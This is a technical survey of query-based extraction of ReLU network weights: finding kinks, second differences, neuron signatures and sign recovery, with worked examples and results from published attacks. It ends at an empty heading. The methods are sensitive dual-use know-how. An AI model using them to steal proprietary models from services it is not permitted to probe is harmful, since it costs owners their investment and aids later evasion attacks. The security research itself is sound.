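# Extracting the parameters of piecewise-linear neural networks and tree models through queries

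## What does it mean to extract a network by querying it?

Model extraction is the reconstruction of a machine-learning model from its answers to chosen inputs. Many companies run trained models on their own servers or ship them inside devices, so that a user can submit an image or a row of numbers and receive a result but cannot see the model's parameters. This arrangement is called query access, and the model being queried is called the oracle. A patient user can often work out the parameters of a large family of neural networks, those whose activation functions are piecewise linear (made of straight pieces). The best-known such activation function is the ReLU. These networks compute functions that are also piecewise linear, and the places where the pieces meet depend on the hidden weights. Decision trees also divide the input space into pieces, and attackers can map them by related methods.

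### Networks and activation functions

The standard target is a fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron. It takes a vector x of d0 numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Layer i multiplies the vector z that reaches it by a matrix A(i), whose entries are the weights, and adds a vector b(i) of biases:

f_i(z) = A(i) z + b(i)

Between one layer and the next, an activation function σ acts on each coordinate separately. With r hidden layers the whole network is the composition

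f = f_(r+1) ∘ σ ∘ f_r ∘ … ∘ σ ∘ f_1

A neuron is one row of a weight matrix, with its bias and activation function. The parameters are all the weights and biases. The architecture is the number of layers and their widths, which papers write as a string such as 784-128-1. A 784-128-1 network takes 784 inputs (the pixels of a small grey image), has 128 hidden neurons and returns one number. It has about 100,000 parameters. The last layer has no activation function, and its output is called the raw output, or logits.

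Three activation functions matter most here:

- ReLU(t) = max(t, 0).
- Leaky ReLU(t) = t if t > 0, and αt otherwise, where the designer fixes α between 0 and 1.
- PReLU(t) = t if t ≥ 0, and st otherwise, where training sets a separate s for each neuron.

The factor α or s is the slope. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, treat ReLU as leaky ReLU with slope 0 and note that the slope must stay below 1 because the attack relies on the change of slope at zero. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, also consider only slopes between 0 and 1, where almost all trained PReLU slopes lie.

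### Regions, critical points and decision boundaries

A network with three inputs, three hidden neurons and one output is enough to show the geometry:

g(x) = 2 ReLU(x1 + 2 x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x3 + 10) − 10

The classifier assigns x to class A if g(x) is positive and to class B otherwise. At x = (0, 1, 0), the inputs to the three ReLUs are 1, −1 and 10. The first and third neurons are active and the second is inactive, so g(x) = 2 + 10 − 10 = 2 and the label is A.

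An input at which the value entering some neuron's activation function is exactly zero is a critical point. The critical points of each neuron in g form a plane, its critical hyperplane:

- H1: x1 + 2 x2 = 1
- H2: x1 = x2
- H3: x3 = −10

The coefficients of each plane are the weights of its neuron, which is why an attacker wants to find the planes. Together they cut the input space into eight linear regions. Inside a region no neuron changes state, and g is a single affine function, that is, a weighted sum plus a constant. Four of the regions lie above H3:

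| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | g(x) where x3 > −10 |
|---|---|---|
| active | active | x1 + 5 x2 + x3 − 2 |
| active | inactive | 2 x1 + 4 x2 + x3 − 2 |
| inactive | active | −x1 + x2 + x3 |
| inactive | inactive | x3 |

Below H3, the constant −10 replaces x3 in every row. If an attacker draws x3 from a standard normal distribution, the chance of a value below −10 is less than one in 10^23. The third neuron is therefore a persistent neuron, meaning that it is active on almost every input tested. A dead neuron is inactive on almost every input.

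In a network with one hidden layer, the critical hyperplanes run straight through the input space, but the critical surfaces of neurons in deeper layers bend. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that, for almost all networks satisfying a mild condition on their regions, a neuron's critical surface bends exactly where it meets the critical surface of a neuron in an earlier layer. The surface is flat between bends, so for a deep neuron "critical hyperplane" means a flat piece of a larger, bent surface.

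The decision boundary is a different surface, where the predicted class changes. For g it is the set where g(x) = 0. In the region where neurons 1 and 2 are both inactive, this is the plane x3 = 0. The boundary bends at H1, where neuron 1 becomes active, and continues as the plane 2 x1 + 4 x2 + x3 = 2. The point (0, ½, 0) is a dual point because it lies on both the decision boundary and H1. The dual points around it form a piece of a line, the dual space, which has two dimensions fewer than the input. Someone who sees only labels has to rely on such bends. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, by Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, explains that crossing a critical hyperplane away from the decision boundary goes unnoticed because the label doesn't change.

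### What the oracle returns

How much an attacker can learn depends on how much the oracle gives back. The usual scale comes from Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, and has five levels:

1. the most likely label alone;
2. that label with its score;
3. the m highest-scoring labels with their scores;
4. the scores of all labels;
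5. the raw output.

Scores are probabilities, which a classifier usually computes from the raw output with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. With two classes and g as the difference between their logits, the input (0, 1, 0) yields the raw output 2, the scores 0.88 for A and 0.12 for B, or just the label A. The attacker loses little information between level 5 and level 4, because the logarithm of the ratio of two scores is the difference of their logits. A full set of exact scores therefore determines the raw output up to one shift common to all classes. Level 1 gives the attacker far less information. A label out of K classes carries at most log2 K bits, as Biswas and colleagues note, which is a single bit for g. The papers call this the hard-label setting, or more plainly, label-only access.

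### What the attacker wants, and what the owner loses

Model owners keep parameters secret partly because they are expensive to obtain. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, list the expenses of collecting training data, training many trial models to find a good configuration, and doing the final training run. Owners also keep parameters secret for security. An attacker who has them can more easily craft inputs that evade a spam or abuse filter, reconstruct recognisable faces from a face-recognition model, or extract credit card numbers from a language model whose training text contained them. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, observe that shipping models inside cameras, drones and cars adds to the exposure by putting valuable models under the physical control of strangers.

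These two worries correspond to two kinds of attacker. A thief wants to stop paying for the service and needs a copy that does the job. Someone on reconnaissance wants to know how this particular model behaves, mistakes included, in order to attack it later. Jagielski and colleagues accordingly separate three goals:

- Task accuracy: the copy gives the correct label as often as possible on inputs from the real task.
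- Fidelity: the copy gives the victim's label as often as possible on inputs from some chosen distribution.
- Functional equivalence: the copy and the victim agree on every input.

The first two differ whenever the victim makes mistakes. Jagielski and Papernot (2020) illustrate this in *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* with a victim whose straight decision boundary misclassifies four points. One copy has a slightly different line but makes the same four errors, while another copy's line classifies every point correctly. The thief would choose the second copy, and the scout would choose the first.

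Most extraction attacks train a copy on the victim's answers. This works well for an attacker who wants to use the copy, but less well for one who wants to study the victim through it. To test how closely such a copy can match the victim, Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a clothing-image classifier with the victim's own starting weights and the same order of training batches, so that only small irregularities in the graphics hardware still varied. The copies matched the victim's labels on 93.7% of test images, but on only 65.7% of uniformly random inputs. Closing that gap requires recovering the weights directly.

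Computers round, so functional equivalence needs a tolerance in practice. Carlini and colleagues, in the 2020 paper, call two models f and h (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set S if

Pr over x in S [ |f(x) − h(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

The outputs differ by more than ε on at most a fraction δ of the set. If δ = 0, they differ by at most ε on every input in the set.

The choice of S matters a good deal. A copy of g that misses H3 and uses plain x3 in place of ReLU(x3 + 10) − 10 is (0, 0)-equivalent to g on the cube where every coordinate lies between −10 and 10. On the larger cube from −20 to 20, a quarter of uniformly drawn inputs fall below H3, so the copy is only (0, ¼)-equivalent, or (10, 0)-equivalent if we bound the worst error instead. It returns the wrong label at (0, 5, −20), where g is 8 and the copy gives −2. A test on ordinary data would never reveal this. For the same reason, high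 agreement is weak evidence about parameters. Biswas and colleagues saw this in practice when they no longer let their search for neuron signs read the victim's weights. The signs became less accurate, but the finished copies still agreed closely with the victim.

No attack can guarantee functional equivalence against every network. Jagielski and colleagues constructed networks with 3k hidden neurons whose output is nonzero on at most a fraction p^(−k) of the inputs, where p is the number of values that each input coordinate can take. Finding those inputs can take on the order of p^k queries, which is 2^80 for 8-bit pixels and k = 10. Practical attacks therefore have to assume that the target is not such a network.

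### Why the exact weights stay out of reach

Knowing a network's output for every input still doesn't uniquely determine its parameters. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the output unchanged. So does multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any c > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by c, because ReLU(ct) = c ReLU(t). In g, the term 2 ReLU(x1 + 2 x2 − 1) is the same function as ReLU(2 x1 + 4 x2 − 2), so no query can reveal which of them the owner stored.

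Rescaling a neuron by a negative factor can change the network's function. For example, ReLU(−x1 − 2 x2 + 1) has the same critical hyperplane H1 but is active on the opposite side of it, so putting it into g would in general give a different function. Attacks therefore tend to first find a neuron's signature, which is its weight vector up to a nonzero factor of unknown sign, and then its sign, which determines the side of the hyperplane where the neuron's input is positive. Reordering and positive rescaling do not change the function, but some networks have further ambiguities that need a fuller theory.

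### The usual assumptions

Most papers on direct weight recovery make nearly the same assumptions. The attacker knows the architecture and the type of activation function, and may submit any vector of real numbers, including ones that no camera or web form would produce. Every layer is fully connected, and the oracle computes in high precision, normally 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues also assumed that the oracle returns its raw output, but they considered only the assumption that the activation function is piecewise linear fundamental to their attack.

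Free choice of inputs does real work in this list. If an interface for g accepted only pixel values between 0 and 1, no query could come near H3, and the faulty copy described above would be the best that anyone could extract. (It would also be all that anyone needed on that interface.)

Precision matters because the attacks compare answers at inputs very close together. In 16-bit arithmetic, the next number after 1 is 1.0009765625, and finer differences are lost to rounding. Qaiss and colleagues give low precision as one reason existing query attacks do not carry over to the 16-bit image networks they study.

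### From query learning to cryptanalysis

Finding hidden neurons by query predates the popularity of ReLUs. In *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries*, Baum (1991) imagined the oracle as a human expert who labels examples on request, and the aim was to learn, not to steal. The target was a network of threshold units, which output one of two values depending on which side of a hyperplane the input lies. Baum and Lang describe the procedure in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*. It starts with two inputs that have different labels, queries their midpoint, keeps the half whose ends still differ, and repeats until it locates a point on a hidden hyperplane. With n input dimensions, n such points on the same hyperplane give n equations for the unit's weights. Baum proved that the method learns networks with up to four hidden units in polynomial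 time, and in tests on random networks with 200 hidden units, it found at least 197 of them in each of five trials. The task is easier with threshold units than with ReLUs because a threshold network's label can change only on a hidden hyperplane, whereas a ReLU network's decision boundary only bends there. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues recast the task as "a cryptanalytic problem in disguise", and much of the later work has come from cryptographers.

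Carlini and colleagues compare neural networks to block ciphers, which use a secret key to encrypt data in fixed-size blocks. A cipher such as AES alternates linear steps with small nonlinear tables called S-boxes, much as a network alternates weight matrices with ReLUs. The key corresponds to the network's parameters, and a query attack corresponds to a chosen-plaintext attack, in which the adversary picks messages and studies their encryptions. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand such attacks. Networks are not designed to withstand them, so Carlini and colleagues thought it would be deeply surprising if networks resisted them.

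The analogy with breaking a cipher has limits, some of which favour the attacker. In a cipher, flipping one input bit disturbs the whole computation. In a ReLU network, changing the input x by a small enough δ changes the output by exactly F δ, where F is a fixed matrix for the region around x. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, name this local linearity as a key reason why efficient extraction is possible. Other differences make the work harder. Cryptanalysts can claim a break if they can tell a cipher's output from random noise, whereas an extraction attack has to produce the parameters, and must work with rounded real numbers instead of exact finite arithmetic. Qaiss and colleagues tested the limits of the analogy in a neighbouring field, the recovery of secrets from a chip's power consumption. In noise-free simulations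 they needed fewer than ten power recordings for a full AES key, but sometimes more than 150,000 for the exact weights of even simple networks. Unlike a nearly correct AES key, which decrypts nothing, an approximate copy of a network is often good enough for a thief, and it took orders of magnitude fewer recordings than the exact weights.

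## How do numeric outputs reveal a ReLU network's weights?

An attacker who sees raw outputs can measure a network's slope at any input by querying two nearby points and dividing the change in output by the distance between them. Inside a linear region, the slope in a given direction is constant. It jumps where the input crosses a critical hyperplane, and the size of the jump depends on the weights of the neuron that switched on or off. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues built a complete extraction procedure on these jumps. They called it a differential attack, after the branch of cryptanalysis that compares the encryptions of slightly different messages.

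### Finding a kink

The search starts on a straight line through the input space. In the running example g, take the inputs (t, 0, 1). Along this line,

g(t, 0, 1) = 2 ReLU(t − 1) − ReLU(t) + 1

The slope is 0 up to t = 0, −1 between t = 0 and t = 1, and 1 after that. The two kinks are where the line crosses H2 and H1.

The simplest way to find a kink is to halve an interval repeatedly, as in Baum and Lang's procedure, but compare the slopes at its ends instead of the labels. Each extra bit of precision requires more queries. Jagielski and colleagues found a shortcut that gives more than 20 bits with a fixed number of queries. If an interval contains exactly one kink, the function consists of two straight segments there, and the attacker can calculate where they meet by extending both from the ends of the interval. On the interval from 0.5 to 2, the segments of g are 1 − t and t − 1. They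 meet at t = 1, with a predicted value of 0, and one more query confirms that g(1, 0, 1) = 0. When an interval contains several kinks, the prediction usually fails, and the attacker splits the interval and tries again.

This check can give a false positive. Between t = −1 and t = 3, the outer segments of g lie on the lines y = 1 and y = t − 1, which meet at t = 2. The true value of g there is also 1, so the search would report a false kink at t = 2 and miss both real ones. Carlini and colleagues found that such false positives are rare in practice. The next step of the attack would also reveal this error, because the slope does not jump at t = 2 in any direction.

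In a network with one hidden layer, a line crosses each critical hyperplane exactly once unless the two are parallel. The line (t, 0, 1) is parallel to H3 and never meets it. A random line meets H3, but the crossing may be far out, so attackers search long stretches of the line.

### From the kink to the weights

The search has shown that x* = (1, 0, 1) is a critical point. To find out whose, the attacker takes a small step ε in some direction v, takes the same step backwards, and computes the second difference

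D(v) = [g(x* + εv) + g(x* − εv) − 2 g(x*)] / ε

Everything that is affine around x* cancels, including the contributions of neurons 2 and 3, which are both active there. Only neuron 1 remains. If a is its weight vector, its input is ε a·v after the forward step and −ε a·v after the backward one. Since ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s) = |s|, this leaves

D(v) = c |a·v|

where c is the weight from the neuron to the output. With ε = 0.1, for instance, g(1.1, 0, 1) and g(0.9, 0, 1) are both 0.1, so the second difference along the first axis is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2. Along the second and third axes it is 4 and 0. The sizes of the three weights are therefore in the ratio 1 : 2 : 0.

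Because of the absolute value, (1, 2, 0) and (1, −2, 0) would give the same three measurements, so the attacker can't yet tell whether the first two weights have the same sign. To find out, the attacker steps in both directions at once. Along (1, 1, 0), weights of the same sign would give 2 + 4 = 6, and weights of opposite sign would give 4 − 2 = 2. The measurement is 6, so the signature is (1, 2, 0). At the other kink on the line, (0, 0, 1), the second differences are −1, −1 and 0 along the axes and 0 along (1, 1, 0). The first two weights therefore have opposite signs, and the signature of neuron 2 is (1, −1, 0). The negative measurements also show that this neuron lowers the output.

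Carlini and colleagues first describe an idealised version that preserves the relative signs by measuring the slope along every axis at the same two points, one on each side of the hyperplane. Those points must lie very close to the hyperplane, and the steps for measuring slopes must be much smaller still, which makes the measurements vulnerable to rounding errors. Stepping straight across the kink allows steps that are orders of magnitude larger, but requires extra tests to recover the relative signs.

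The bias follows from the definition of a critical point, a·x* + b = 0. With a = (1, 2, 0) and x* = (1, 0, 1), the bias is −1. Measurements at the kink cannot determine the neuron's sign, because −a and −b would give the same second differences. The sign has to be found in a separate step, and *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) gives methods for doing so without an exponential search.

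Once the attacker knows the hidden neurons and their signs, the last layer is easy. The output is a weighted sum of hidden values that the attacker can now compute, plus a constant. For g there are four unknowns, and four queries are enough:

| Input | Hidden values | g |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 10 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 11 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1, 0, 10 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0, 1, 10 | −1 |

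Solving the four equations gives output weights 2, −1 and 1 and a constant of −10, which completes the extraction. In practice, attackers use more points than unknowns and take the least-squares solution, so rounding errors partly average out. Jagielski and colleagues reuse the critical points already found, so this step requires no further queries.

### The first attacks on one hidden layer

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea of reading weights from a jump in slope. It considered services that explain a decision by returning the gradient, the vector of slopes along all input axes, which shows how much each pixel or number mattered. With gradients, one subtraction replaces the series of second differences. On the two sides of H1 near (1, 0, 1), the gradients of g are (1, 5, 1) and (−1, 1, 1). Their difference is (2, 4,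 0), which also gives the relative signs of the weights. For a network with h hidden neurons, no biases and linearly independent weight vectors, Milli and colleagues proved that on the order of h log h gradient queries are enough, however many inputs the network has. An attacker without gradients can estimate each one from ordinary queries, which multiplies the number of queries by about the number of inputs.

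Milli and colleagues did not provide an implementation with that proof, but they also tested a cruder method, training a copy to match the victim's gradients. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks through model explanations, cites their result that a copy of a small handwritten-digit classifier reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, while reaching the same accuracy from labels needed 1,000 queries.

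Jagielski and colleagues removed the need for gradients in 2019 by introducing the two-segment search, the second differences and the combined-direction test. On digit classifiers with one hidden layer, their copies matched the victim's label on all 10,000 test images for networks of up to 50,000 parameters, and on all but two images at 100,000 parameters. The largest attack took about 1.2 million (2^20.2) queries.

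Despite those averages, about one slope estimate in 10,000 was badly wrong. A single wrong weight also makes the neuron's bias wrong, because the attacker computes the bias from the weights, and a wrong bias affects the output on every input for which the neuron is active. In one bad case, a copy with 128 hidden neurons matched only 80% of the victim's labels. Jagielski and colleagues raised the agreement to 99.75% by keeping the extracted weights fixed and training only the last layer and a correction to the biases. They did not extend the attack to deeper networks, partly because errors in one layer would grow in the next.

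### Peeling off the layers

A line through the input space of a deeper network crosses critical surfaces from every layer, and the attacker cannot tell from a single kink which layer produced it. Carlini and colleagues identify first-layer neurons by looking for repeated signatures. Any two critical points of a first-layer neuron yield the same signature, whereas a deeper neuron's critical surface bends and usually yields a different one in each region. The attacker therefore collects enough critical points to have at least two from every neuron, which takes well over N log N points for a network of N neurons, and keeps the signatures that recur.

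Once the attacker knows the first layer's weights and signs, they can compute the values that enter the second layer for any input without querying the oracle. Cryptographers call this peeling off a layer. The remaining network has one layer fewer, but the attacker can't control its inputs individually, because changing one pixel shifts many hidden values. So the attacker steps in several random directions from a critical point, computes how each step changes the hidden values, measures the jump in slope for each direction, and solves a system of linear equations for the neuron's weights.

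Each critical point reveals only some of a neuron's weights. On average, half of the neurons in the previous layer are inactive there and output zero, and a weight that multiplies zero doesn't affect the network's output. Suppose a second-layer neuron has the weights (1, −2, 3, 5). At one critical point, where the fourth neuron below it is inactive, the attacker might recover (2, −4, 6, ?). At another, where the third is inactive, they might recover (−3, 6, ?, −15). In both, the second entry is −2 times the first, which suggests that they belong to the same neuron. Dividing each vector by its first entry gives (1, −2, 3, ?) and (1, −2, ?, 5), which merge into (1, −2, 3, 5). A partial signature starting (1, 4, …) would have to come from a different neuron. The test needs at least two shared entries, because a single entry can always be made to match by rescaling.

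Measured ratios never agree exactly, so Carlini and colleagues treat each partial signature as a node in a graph, link two nodes if enough of their entries agree to within 10^−5, and take each connected cluster as one neuron. Within a cluster, they use the median of the measured ratios to set the scale between entries. They also avoid using a weight close to zero as the reference entry, because dividing by it would spread its large relative error to all the others.

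Rolnick and Körding had taken a more geometric approach to deep networks in 2019. They fit a hyperplane to nearby points on a critical surface, then test points far away on the same hyperplane. If the surface is still there, the neuron is in the first layer, so counting such hyperplanes gives the layer's width without prior knowledge of the architecture. For the next layer, they follow a surface until it crosses one they already know, and how much it bends there gives the weight between the two neurons. Their theory covers any depth, but in experiments they recovered only the first layer of networks with three or four layers. They recovered both layers of two-layer networks, though sometimes with a small fraction of the second layer's weights missing.

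### Keeping errors from growing

Rounding makes slopes measured over small steps imprecise. In the attack by Carlini and colleagues, second differences alone give the first layer's weights to about 20 bits, an error of roughly 10^−6. The error grows to about 10^−4 by the second layer, which is too large for the attack to recover the third.

To correct the rough copy, the attacker returns to the positions of the kinks. The attacker uses the copy to calculate points that should be critical for a given neuron, scattered over its hyperplane. These points are slightly off because the copy's weights are. A search along a short segment through each point finds the true critical point nearby, and a new linear system gives the weights for which all the corrected points are critical. Because the points can lie far apart on the hyperplane, a tiny error in the position of each barely tilts the plane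 through them.

The segments have to be short, or the search will hit some other neuron's hyperplane. Carlini and colleagues make them so short that about half of the searches find nothing. They also use a fitting method that tolerates outliers, and keep the old weights if the fit still fails. This refinement reduced the relative error in a layer's weights from 2^−15 to 2^−35 or better.

### The 2020 results

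In its best-known result, the 2020 attack extracted a 784-128-1 network with about 100,000 parameters, trained on handwritten digits. It took 2^21.5 queries, or about three million, and less than an hour of computing. The copy's output differed from the victim's by at most about 2^−25. The table compares the attack with earlier ones in the cases where Carlini and colleagues ran both. The earlier attack is that of Jagielski and colleagues for networks with one hidden layer, and that of Rolnick and Körding for networks with two.

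| Network | Queries, earlier attack | Worst error, earlier attack | Queries, 2020 attack | Worst error, 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 2^18.2 | 2^4.5 | 2^19.2 | 2^−27.4 |
| 784-128-1 | 2^20.2 | 2^5.1 | 2^21.5 | 2^−24.7 |
| 10-10-10-1 | 2^22 | 2^−3.4 | 2^16.0 | 2^−38.0 |
| 10-20-20-1 | 2^25 | failed ten times | 2^17.1 | 2^−38.7 |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | not compared | not compared | 2^17.8 | 2^−23.4 |
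| 80-40-20-1 | not compared | not compared | 2^18.5 | 2^−40.4 |

Carlini and colleagues' method is far more precise than earlier work in every comparison. They also claim it needs 100 times fewer queries, which fits the comparison with Rolnick and Körding, but they used at least twice as many queries as Jagielski and colleagues.

These networks are small, with at most three hidden layers. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) later showed in *Navigating the Deep* that the 2020 method of signature recovery breaks down beyond about that depth, and they fixed it well enough to extract narrow networks with eight hidden layers.

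### Fewer queries in 2026

Two papers from 2026 reduce the number of queries, one by using fewer queries to measure each critical point and the other by measuring fewer critical points.

The 2020 attack uses a single output number, although most classifiers return one per class. In *Beyond Scalar Probes*, Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) use all of them. Suppose g had a second output, to which neuron 1 contributed with weight −1 instead of 2. Crossing H1 would change the gradients of the two outputs by (2, 4, 0) and (−1, −2, 0), both multiples of the signature (1, 2, 0). In general, the changes form a rank-one matrix, whose rows are all multiples of a single vector. Rounding errors affect each row separately, so Abad and colleagues estimate the common direction from all the rows with a singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the closest rank-one matrix.

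For a first-layer neuron with 784 inputs, their method takes 1,570 queries after the critical point is known, compared with 6,268 for the 2020 method in 64-bit arithmetic. The newer method measures a full gradient on each side of the hyperplane, using 785 queries a side, and keeps the relative signs. The older one uses four queries for each of 784 axes and 783 combined directions. Abad and colleagues also ran a variant of the newer method that reads only one output. It took the same number of queries, so the extra outputs improve accuracy but don't reduce the number of queries.

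The improvement depends on the precision of the oracle's arithmetic. In 64-bit arithmetic, all the methods found the signature's direction almost perfectly. In 32-bit arithmetic, on networks trained to read digits, the typical largest error in a neuron's normalised weights and bias fell from 0.0041 with the 2020 method to 0.00082. In 16-bit arithmetic, the error was 0.22 with either method, and only about 1% of the attempted crossings of a single hyperplane were usable. Longer steps helped in 64-bit arithmetic, at around 55,000 queries per neuron, but made things worse in 32-bit arithmetic because about half of them crossed another hyperplane without being detected.

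Abad and colleagues tested networks with one hidden layer of 8 or 32 neurons and gave every method the same estimated critical point. Their figures therefore cover only one step of an attack. A full extraction would also have to search for critical points, recover the signs and extract any deeper layers.

To sort kinks by layer, attackers usually compute a signature for every candidate point, which takes more queries as the number of inputs grows, and then discard most of the results. *Geometric Critical Point Screening* (Duan and Tang, 2026) reduces this waste by searching along three parallel lines in one plane. A first-layer neuron's hyperplane cuts that plane in a straight line, so the neuron's three critical points are in line with one another. In the plane x3 = 1, for example, H1 crosses the lines x2 = 0, x2 = 1 and x2 = 2 at x1 = 1, −1 and −3, in equal steps. A deeper neuron's surface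 will often bend between the search lines and break the pattern. The attacker can therefore pick out first-layer points before computing many signatures, and the number of queries grows with the product of the input size and the first layer's width rather than with the number of neurons in the whole network.

Duan and Tang report that, on a network with 784 inputs and eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, their method recovered the first layer's signatures with 3.2% of the queries and 1.7% of the time that existing methods needed. For the second layer, it needed 0.1% of the queries and 3.7% of the time. The second-layer search stays inside a region where every first-layer neuron is active, which requires the network to have more inputs than first-layer neurons. The method suits this deep, narrow network well because seven-eighths of the hidden neurons lie beyond the first layer, and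 a search that didn't sort kinks by layer would mostly find theirs. An attacker would gain nothing from the sorting on a network with a single hidden layer, because all the kinks belong to that layer.

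## How is each neuron's sign found from numeric outputs?

Second differences give a neuron's signature but not its sign. An attacker who picks the wrong sign computes a wrong hidden value for every input off the neuron's hyperplane. Those hidden values are the coefficients in the linear systems that the attacker solves for the next layer's weights, so the error carries through to every later layer.

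Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, found that signature recovery in later layers fails if even one earlier sign is wrong. They also reversed signs in a finished network to see how much its predictions changed. The network had eight hidden layers of 128 neurons and was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Reversing one sign in the second layer reduced agreement with the original predictions to 94.5%. With five reversed signs, agreement was between 55% and 68%, and with 28 it was 27%.

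### The preimage test

If the attacker can control a layer's inputs freely, finding each sign takes one small calculation. The attacker looks for an input step that changes the value entering one neuron but not the values entering the others in its layer. Such a step is a preimage of the desired change. For neuron 1 of g, the step (⅓, ⅓, 0) raises x1 + 2 x2 by 1 and leaves x1 − x2 and x3 unchanged. From the critical point (1, 0, 1), a step forwards raises g by 2, and a step backwards doesn't change g because the ReLU's output stays at 0. The forward side is therefore the active side, so the signature (1, 2, 0) has the right sign. If only the backward step had changed the output, the attacker would have negated the signature and the bias.

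Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a cheaper way to settle a whole layer at once, which they call SOE, for "system of equations". At (0, 1, 0), the gradient of g is (2, 4, 1). The attacker writes it as a combination of the three signatures:

c1 (1, 2, 0) + c2 (1, −1, 0) + c3 (0, 0, 1) = (2, 4, 1)

The solution is c1 = 2, c2 = 0 and c3 = 1. The zero means neuron 2 is inactive at this input. The attacker's formula for that neuron, x1 − x2, gives −1 there, so its sign is right. The other two neurons are active, and their formulas give positive values, 1 and 10, so their signs are right too. For a layer of d neurons, the method needs d + 1 queries.

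Both methods require the attacker to be able to move a layer's inputs in as many independent directions as the layer has neurons. The number of available directions shrinks with depth because inactive neurons pass nothing on. Canales-Martínez and colleagues measured this reduction in a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons. On average, an attacker could move the inputs to the second layer in 127 independent directions, those to the third in 80, and those to the fifth and later layers in 68. The attacker can usually avoid this reduction at the second layer by finding an input at which every first-layer neuron is active. The methods therefore work on the first two hidden layers of any network that doesn't widen. In deeper layers, they are likely to work only if each layer has about half as many neurons as the one before.

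### Trying every combination

For other networks, the 2020 attack tried every combination of signs. A layer of d neurons has 2^d combinations, or about 10^77 for 256 neurons. The number of queries stays manageable, but the computing time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Foerster and colleagues timed this search on small networks with two hidden layers. It took a little over three minutes for a layer of 20 neurons, and they estimated that it would take about 36 hours for 25 neurons and two months for 30.

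### The neuron wiggle

Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed the exponential search with a method they call the neuron wiggle. The attacker starts from a critical point of the target neuron and takes a small step that changes the neuron's value as much as possible. The other neurons can change too, but the attacker hopes they change much less. The best direction for the step is the neuron's own signature. In a deeper layer, the attacker uses the direction closest to the signature that a small change in the input can produce there.

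Let e_k be the change in the value entering neuron k, and c_k the effect on the output of a unit change in what that neuron passes on. For a target neuron j, the changes in output on the two sides are

active side: c_j e_j + N

inactive side: −N

where N is the sum of c_k e_k over the other active neurons in the layer. The target's own contribution appears only on the active side, so the attacker takes the side with the larger change in absolute value to be the active one.

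At (1, 0, 1) in the running example, a step along (1, 2, 0) changes the values entering the three neurons at rates 5, −1 and 0. The output weights are 2, −1 and 1, so g changes at a rate of 10 + 1 = 11. In the opposite direction, the ReLU blocks neuron 1 and only neuron 2 contributes, so g changes at a rate of 1 in absolute value. A step of 0.1 moves g from 0 to 1.1 in the first direction and to −0.1 in the second. The signature (1, 2, 0) points to the side with the larger change, so its sign is correct.

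The target's contribution usually stands out even in a wide layer. Canales-Martínez and colleagues estimate its size for a layer of n neurons whose weight vectors have length 1 and random directions. A step of length 1 along the target's weights changes its value by 1. For any other neuron, the change is a sum of n terms of about ±1/n. Such a sum behaves like a random walk and typically comes to about 1/√n. The changes across the layer are therefore

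(1, 0, …, 0) + (0, ±1/√n, …, ±1/√n)

The second vector also has a length of almost 1, so the target changes about as much as all the other neurons combined. If the attacker controls only d directions, the target's change falls to about √(d/n), or about 0.52 for 68 directions and 256 neurons, while the combined change of the other neurons stays the same. The method therefore becomes gradually less reliable as the attacker controls fewer directions, whereas SOE fails once there are too few independent equations.

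If the target's contribution and N have opposite signs, the wiggle identifies the correct side only when the target's contribution is more than twice as large as N in absolute value. Suppose neuron 1 of g had the output weight −2 instead of 2, and the attacker wanted the sign of neuron 2. At the critical point (1, 1, 1), a step along (1, −1, 0) makes neuron 2 contribute −2 and neuron 1 contribute +2, so the output doesn't change. The opposite step, to neuron 2's inactive side, changes the output by −2, so the attacker would wrongly pick that side as the active one. At (0, 0, 1), another critical point of neuron 2, neuron 1 is inactive. The output there changes by −2 on neuron 2's active side and 0 on its inactive side, so the attacker would pick the correct side.

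Attackers therefore repeat the wiggle at many critical points and take a majority vote. This works well in most layers because the coefficients c_k also vary between points. In the last hidden layer they are constant, so the vote can give the wrong sign for a neuron with an unfavourable output weight, however many points the attacker tries.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues wrote a separate method for that layer. A second difference gives a neuron's output weight regardless of the neuron's sign. For any input, the attacker then knows the two amounts the neuron might add to the output, one for each sign. Enough random inputs give a linear system that determines the correct sign for every neuron in the layer. All these methods rely on the fact that a ReLU outputs zero on its inactive side, which isn't true of leaky activations. They also need numeric outputs, so label-only attacks use different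 tests.

### The test on a network with 1.2 million parameters

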